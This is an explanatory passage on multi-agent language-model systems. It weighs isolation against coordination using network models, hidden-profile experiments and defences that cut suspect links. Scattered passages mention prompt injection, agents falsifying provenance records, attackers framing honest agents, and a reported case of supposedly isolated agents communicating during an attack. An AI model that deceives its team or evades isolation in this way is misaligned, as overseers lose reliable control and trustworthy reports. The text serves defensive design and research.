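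A withdrawn claim may have other support. If the annual report also showed that the northern division grew fastest, claim 5 could stay with a new source. But the software has to keep only claims whose support still leads back to a first-hand source. Suppose the analyst saved the growth figure from the planner's notes, and the planner later refreshed its notes from the analyst's. Each copy now supports the other, so both would survive the loss of the original if the software checked only that some support remained.

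Language models make it hard to record which sources a claim depends on. The sum of two spreadsheet cells depends only on those cells, but a model's answer may depend on anything in its context. If the record lists everything the agent read, then after a long job almost every claim is linked to almost every other, and one retraction invalidates most of the work. Listing only the sources that the agent cites may leave out the ones that mattered. Batra and colleagues found that agents often choose an answer before writing their argument for it, which suggests that such citations are an unreliable guide. A practical compromise is to require exact links for figures and quotations, which software can check against the source, and to treat other claims as less certain.

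An agent can also falsify the record, for example by presenting a rumour as its own observation. Signatures show who made an entry but not whether it is true. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes storing the evidence behind agents' reputations in an ordinary database and publishing a short digital fingerprint of it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. If someone later changed the evidence, it would no longer match the published fingerprint. An entry that was false when the agent made it would still match.

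Common messaging protocols for agents don't solve this problem. Khan and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol support authenticated messages, but that agents still can't reconstruct why others acted as they did. Gossip would make retraction harder still, because a correction has to reach every agent that received the original claim, including any that were offline when the correction went out. An agent that missed it could spread the old claim again unless the others kept a record of the retraction and so recognised the claim when it came back.

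## How isolation trades off against coordination

A false claim is hard to withdraw once it has spread, so a designer may prefer to limit how far claims can spread. Isolation is any limit on which agents may exchange information, when, or through which channels. In the team of five, a manager could stop the analyst from hearing the reader, or could let the two compare figures only after each has opened the spreadsheet alone.

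Isolation keeps an error local and helps keep agents' errors independent, which makes voting useful. It can also stop a group from settling on one approach before anybody has tried the others properly. But corrections stay local too, and agents that can't talk may duplicate work or fail to combine evidence that only makes sense together.

### Researchers who see fewer results

A well-known argument for limiting communication comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated researchers who learn from their own experiments and those of colleagues they are linked to. He based the simulation on a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

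In his introductory example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D, who favour the new one, test it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

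| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both experiments give misleading results like these is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 per cent confident in the new treatment and would have tested it again.

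The trap exists because researchers choose what to study. If evidence about the new treatment kept arriving regardless of what they chose, the group could recover. The model therefore fits agents that choose between search strategies or tools better than it fits agents that all read the same spreadsheet.

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of three networks: a cycle, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours; a wheel, which is a cycle with one member linked to everybody; and a complete graph, in which everybody sees everybody else's results. At every network size he tested, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often and those in the complete graph least often. When researchers in the complete graph did find it, they were the fastest.

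He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. In the six-researcher networks, the share of possible links present predicted reliability better than any other common measure. How evenly the links were distributed among researchers made no difference, so the wheel did worse than the cycle because of its extra links rather than its hub. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in the complete graph as in the most reliable network. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, researchers in the complete graph were almost three times as likely to have all abandoned it by the next round.

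In a 2010 follow-up paper, Zollman attributed the benefit of sparse networks to a temporary diversity of opinion. A sparse network preserves diversity because researchers are slower to change one another's minds. Researchers who start with extreme beliefs also preserve it, even when communication is unrestricted, because their beliefs take more evidence to shift.

### How narrow the effect is

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher tried her preferred treatment 1,000 times per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats the simulations with a wider range of values and calls the cycle's advantage in reliability over the complete graph the Zollman effect.

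With ten researchers, the effect was below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5 per cent of the time or more. Misleading experiments become rare as the difference between the treatments' success rates grows. About 46 per cent of 1,000-patient experiments have fewer than 500 successes if the treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent do if it works 52.5 per cent of the time.

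The effect also shrinks when researchers run larger experiments or work in larger groups. In a group of 100, with the two treatments as close as in Zollman's version, the complete graph found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle found it in all of them. The complete graph took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977, which is a long delay for a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

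Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete graph to be more reliable than the cycle in this model, but small changes to the model can make it so. They cite a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The complete graph did better when researchers did this often enough. They also cite Holman and Bruner (2015), who added biased researchers that only try to win others over to their view. Better-connected groups did better there too. The researchers in Zollman's own model are all honest, so his result is no evidence that sparse networks resist liars.

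Cutting communication is an odd remedy for the Zollman effect, because the effect appears when good data are scarce, and cutting links gives each researcher even less. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest keeping the links and either having some researchers persist with the less promising option or requiring more data before anyone rejects it. A team of language-model agents could do the first by assigning one agent to keep testing the unpopular approach while everyone sees all the results.

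### Evidence that nobody pools

In Zollman's model, every experiment provides the same kind of evidence, so a researcher with few links can still learn the answer by waiting. Isolation does much more harm when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence.

Suppose four agents are choosing between suppliers A and B. All four know the same two advantages of A, and each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't. Together they know four advantages of B, but each agent alone sees two for A and only one for B. If the advantages matter equally, B is the better supplier, but without discussion all four agents vote for A. Adding more agents with the same partial view doesn't help, because the errors come from how the evidence is divided rather than from chance, so they don't cancel out.

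Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the experimental design in 1985 and found that groups often miss the better option because their members mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind, to test groups of language-model agents. In their 2026 results, groups whose members each held part of the evidence chose correctly about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for a single agent that had all of it. The groups tended to reach agreement from the shared evidence before members had disclosed the rest.

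The agents in those groups could talk to one another, so missing links don't explain the failure. A link only helps if agents use it to share what only they know. In the honest version of the turnip puzzles, where every agent read everyone else's testimony before the discussion began, most groups found the object. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but having each agent list its evidence before it argues for an answer is an easy precaution.

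### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for containment

Niu and colleagues express the trade-off as a minimum number of links needed for accuracy and a maximum number that still allows containment. In some cases, no network satisfies both limits.

To find the minimum, they apply the jury theorem to each agent's neighbourhood. Each agent has a private signal that is right with probability $p$ and hears one independent signal from each of its $d$ neighbours. It follows the majority of all $d+1$ signals and breaks ties at random. If each signal is right 65 per cent of the time, accuracy rises as follows.

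| Links per agent | Signals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 9 | 82.8% |
| 14 | 15 | 88.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 88.7% |
| 16 | 17 | 90.1% |

The fifteenth link doesn't improve an agent's accuracy, because it gives the agent an even number of signals, which can tie. For every agent to be right at least 90 per cent of the time, each needs a minimum of $k_\star = 16$ links.

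For the maximum, the researchers use the spectral threshold from epidemic theory. Let $\tau$ be the exposure that a contaminated agent causes along one link before it is corrected, and let $q$, the susceptibility, be the chance that exposure leads to adoption. With $\rho$ as the spectral radius, the reproduction number is

$$R=q\,\tau\,\rho$$

The spectral radius is at least the average number of links, and the average is at least the smallest number that any agent has. In a network that meets the accuracy target, that smallest number is at least $k_\star$. It follows that

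$$R\;\ge\;q\,\tau\,k_\star$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, no network can meet the accuracy target and stay below the epidemic threshold. If it is less than 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly $k_\star$ links does both, provided that such a network exists for that number of agents. It also has the lowest reproduction number of any network that is accurate enough. When all agents have the same number of links $k$, the workable range is

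$$k_\star\;\le\;k\;<\;\frac{1}{q\,\tau}$$

Niu and colleagues work through a case with 32 agents, signals that are right 65 per cent of the time, a target of 90 per cent, and a $\tau$ of 0.12.

| Susceptibility $q$ | $R$ with 16 links each | $1/(q\tau)$ | Workable links per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12.5 | None |

With the most sceptical agents, even the complete graph is below the threshold, so a designer only has to supply enough links. At a susceptibility of one third, the designer has to choose an intermediate number of links. At two thirds, 16 links are too many for containment and 12 are too few for accuracy. The dividing line between these last two cases is a susceptibility of about 0.52.

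Better evidence can solve the problem in the last row, although rearranging links can't. If each signal were right 75 per cent of the time instead of 65, seven signals would reach the target. The minimum would fall from 16 links to 6, and the reproduction number at that minimum would be 0.48 even with a susceptibility of two thirds. Making agents check claims before adopting them would also help, because it lowers $q$.

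An outbreak can occur even below the threshold. The researchers simulated the 32 agents 500 times for each setting and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents became contaminated. With a susceptibility of one third, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs when each agent had 16 links and 19.6 per cent when each had 30. With a susceptibility of two thirds, the figures were 26.6 and 58.4 per cent. The risk rises gradually as links are added, with no sudden jump where $R$ passes 1.

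The accuracy calculation assumes that the agents' signals are independent, which is optimistic for language models. If the agents were all right or all wrong together 30 per cent of the time, as in the simple model of correlated votes, accuracy could never exceed 89.5 per cent. The agents would then miss the target however many links they had and however sceptical they were.

### When adding links doesn't add exposure

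The maximum depends on the assumption that each new link carries as much exposure as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also consider senders with a fixed budget $b$, which each one divides equally among its recipients. With $d$ recipients, each link carries exposure $b/d$, so a contaminated sender contaminates on average

$$d\times q\times\frac{b}{d}=q\,b$$

other agents early in an outbreak. The number of links cancels out. In matrix terms, dividing each sender's column by its number of recipients makes every column add up to 1, and a matrix of this kind has a spectral radius of 1. The reproduction number is therefore $qb$ in sparse and dense networks alike, including networks with hubs.

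Network shape can still affect how far a claim eventually spreads. With a budget of 1.8 and a susceptibility of two thirds, the reproduction number was 1.2 at every density, but the share of simulations with an outbreak ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent.

Fixed exposure per link better describes a shared channel, where a post reaches every reader at full strength. An agent that has to write to each colleague separately in a limited number of turns is closer to having a fixed budget. The codeword experiment by Xie and colleagues falls between the two. The fitted transmission rate per link fell from 0.92 in the one-way chain to 0.37 in the complete graph, but each agent in the complete graph sent to four others instead of one, so the total per sender rose from 0.92 to 1.48. The total would have stayed at 0.92 under a fixed budget and risen to 3.68 under fixed exposure per link.

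Dividing a fixed budget among more links may also weaken the honest signals that agents need for accuracy. The accuracy calculation leaves out this effect and counts every neighbour's signal in full.

The test with six copies of grok-4.3 supports only a small part of this theory. Because the model always followed the displayed reliability scores, the test confirms that more links mean more exposure when each link carries the same message. It didn't measure whether extra links made honest agents more accurate, so it provides no evidence that an intermediate number of links is best. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

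### Errors and costs in working teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams with different amounts of communication on six sets of practical tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. The study, revised in 2026, covers 260 combinations of task set, language model and architecture, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

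They tested a single agent and four kinds of team. "Independent" agents worked without communicating, and a program joined their outputs. "Decentralised" agents all debated with one another. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator assigned work and checked the results. "Hybrid" teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers.

| Architecture | Average success | Error rate relative to single agent | Trace-level amplification | Turns per task |
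|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The study measures two kinds of error amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's task failure rate divided by the single agent's. The study reports values of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the ratios calculated from the average success rates in the table. Trace-level amplification is the amount of extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the text in the agents' logs.

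Independent agents failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for a single agent, so the trace-level figure of 17.2 does not mean that they failed 17 times as often. The figure is also hard to interpret because the same study records no coordination failures among independent agents, which had nothing to coordinate. In an analysis that accounted for other features of the teams, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on success.

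These results don't show that isolated agents are generally worse, because the program that joined the independent agents' outputs didn't compare them or take a vote. A wrong answer went straight into the result, so the team had the drawbacks of isolation without the error correction that independent answers make possible.

Checking by other agents caught some errors. Kim and colleagues found that 24.1 per cent of the independent agents' work left out something established earlier, compared with 11.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent for centralised ones. But hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication, also had the highest rate of coordination failures, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 1.8 per cent for centralised ones.

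How much a team helped depended mostly on whether the task could be divided. On financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and single agents 34.9 per cent. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. Even independent agents did 57 per cent better than a single agent on this task, so working in parallel accounted for much of the gain, rather than conversation.

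Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. The single agent succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, hybrid teams 34.6 per cent and independent agents 17.0 per cent. A single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team split these steps among three agents, although the first two needed almost no work.

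Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Adding agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks, and this finding held up best under the researchers' statistical checks. They also report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised or decentralised teams, and five times as many as hybrid ones. Using a single agent may therefore be the most token-efficient form of isolation, although no other agent is there to catch its mistakes.

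### Ways to isolate agents partially

Where a task does need several agents, designers can limit some exchanges and allow others.

| Measure | Can a false claim circulate? | Can a correction get back to the source? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers before discussion | Only once discussion starts | Yes, during discussion | Delay and duplicated work |
| One-way links | No, but it can flow downstream | No | Early agents don't learn of their errors |
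| Gateways between groups | Freely within a group, but between groups only through the gateway | Only through the gateway | Lost detail and reliance on the gateway |
| Cutting suspect links | Until somebody detects it | Not across a cut link | Some honest agents lose contact |

In the calculation by Niu and colleagues, an agent needs each neighbour's signal only once, whereas a false claim multiplies because the links stay open. Collecting independent answers first takes advantage of this difference. If all 32 agents commit to an answer, exchange answers once and take a vote, the majority is right about 96 per cent of the time, assuming independent signals. A false claim held by one agent counts as one vote in 32, and nobody relays it.

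This doesn't help with a hidden profile, in which the independent answers are unanimous and wrong. A team that suspects its evidence is divided should have agents record their evidence along with their answers and hold the discussion even if everyone agrees.

One-way links to a single decision-maker also prevent reports from circulating, so the spectral radius is zero. The minimum of 16 links came from an accuracy target that applied to every agent, but many teams need only one correct final answer. If 16 agents each sent one report to a decision-maker, it could combine them with its own signal and be right 90.1 per cent of the time. The decision-maker couldn't warn the others about an error, though, and they would remain only 65 per cent accurate, so this arrangement isn't enough if they also act on their own conclusions.

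### What gateways filter out

A gateway is an agent that passes information between groups, usually as a summary. Like a hub that checks claims, it can stop true claims as well as false ones. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates how much information this loses. In the paper's model, an agent that receives $b$ items keeps each with probability $Cb^{-\delta}$, where $C$ is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and $\delta$ measures how quickly crowding makes the agent overlook items.

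If one agent reads all $N$ findings, it keeps $C\,N^{1-\delta}$ of them on average. With $k$ levels of agents, each reads $N^{1/k}$ items, and a finding has to survive $k$ summaries. The expected number that reach the top is

$$N\times\left(C\,N^{-\delta/k}\right)^k=C^k\,N^{1-\delta}$$

Each agent forgets less when its workload is smaller, but the repeated summaries cancel that benefit exactly, leaving an extra loss by the factor $C$ for each added level.

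He estimated $C$ at 0.57 and $\delta$ at 0.34 from the logs of a research agent. From other logs, he estimated that about one in sixteen instructions between agents leads to work that misses the point. These figures imply that adding one level of gateways leaves 54 per cent of the findings that a single reader would keep. Out of 100 findings, the formula gives about 12 kept by a single reader and about 6 kept with gateways.

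Gateways also reduce the number of items the top agent reads. If each item has a 2 per cent chance of being false, an agent that reads 100 findings has only a 13 per cent chance of encountering no falsehoods ($0.98^{100}$). With ten gateways, it reads ten summaries, and the chance rises to 82 per cent ($0.98^{10}$). Balancing the two effects, He finds that two or three levels are best for realistic workloads.

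The second calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be false than a single finding, which is reasonable if the gateway checks what it passes on. If it doesn't, and any falsehood among the ten makes the summary false, the chance of avoiding every falsehood would fall back to 13 per cent, and the gateways would lose half the findings without protecting anyone.

The estimate of lost findings, on the other hand, may be too high. He counted a search result as kept only if the agent referred to it in its next turn, so results that the agent rightly ignored count as losses. He also measured $C$ only at steps where an agent picks through search results, and a real gateway may do better at summarising a colleague's report.

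Losses matter most for facts that only one agent knows. If ten agents report the same fact, it will probably survive in one of the summaries. In a hidden profile, only one agent knows each advantage of supplier B, so each has only one chance to be included. A gateway can reduce this risk by forwarding short lists of unusual findings without summarising them, or by letting agents in other groups request the originals.

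### Cutting suspect links

Other defences leave the links open until they detect a problem. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a team's messages as a graph and uses a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, to find agents that behave abnormally. It then changes the links to contain the attack. The researchers report that it recovered more than 40 per cent of performance under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads.

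*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tracks how the messages change over time. It scores each agent for risk and each link for how readily it could carry an attack. It then cuts the riskiest links and can isolate a whole group of compromised agents. With agents running GPT-4o, it reduced toxic output by 58 per cent while the agents still succeeded on more than 90 per cent of their tasks.

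These figures show that cutting links can limit an attack without stopping the work, but they don't show how many of the agents that lost their links were honest. A team with spare agents can finish most of its tasks after losing a few honest members, so its success rate could be high even if false alarms were frequent.

False alarms can outnumber real detections even when the detector is good. In a team of 100 agents with one compromised, a detector that flags 95 per cent of compromised agents and 5 per cent of honest ones will flag, on average, 0.95 compromised agents and 4.95 honest ones, so about 84 per cent of flagged agents are honest. Cutting off every flagged agent is worthwhile only if containing a compromised agent prevents more than about five times the harm that losing an honest one causes. If the detector screens the team every round and its mistakes are independent, about 40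 per cent of the honest agents will have lost their links after ten rounds.

In the case with 32 agents, each agent had just enough links to reach the accuracy target. Losing one honest neighbour lowers an agent's accuracy from 90.1 to 88.7 per cent, below the target. A designer who plans to cut links therefore needs to start with more than the minimum, which keeps the reproduction number higher until the detector acts. Agents can have up to 24 links when susceptibility is one third, which is enough to allow for cuts, but they can have almost no extra links when susceptibility is near the dividing line of 0.52.

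The most harmful false alarms may also be the most likely. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour could flag the only agent with the right answer, such as a checker that has opened the spreadsheet and contradicts everyone else. Isolating that agent would remove the correction and leave the error in place. An attacker might try to cause this by making an honest agent look suspicious.

A more cautious system could stop other agents from relaying a suspect's claims but still send those claims to a separate checker. An honest dissenter could then show its evidence, and the system could restore the dissenter's links. The checker adds delay and could be wrong, so this approach suits claims with a source that someone can open, such as a spreadsheet cell.

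All these measures depend on the limits holding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A team that counts its agents' answers as independent should therefore test whether the agents are isolated. One simple test is to give a single agent a harmless random codeword and check whether it appears in the others' output. If it does, the agents' matching answers may also have a common origin.
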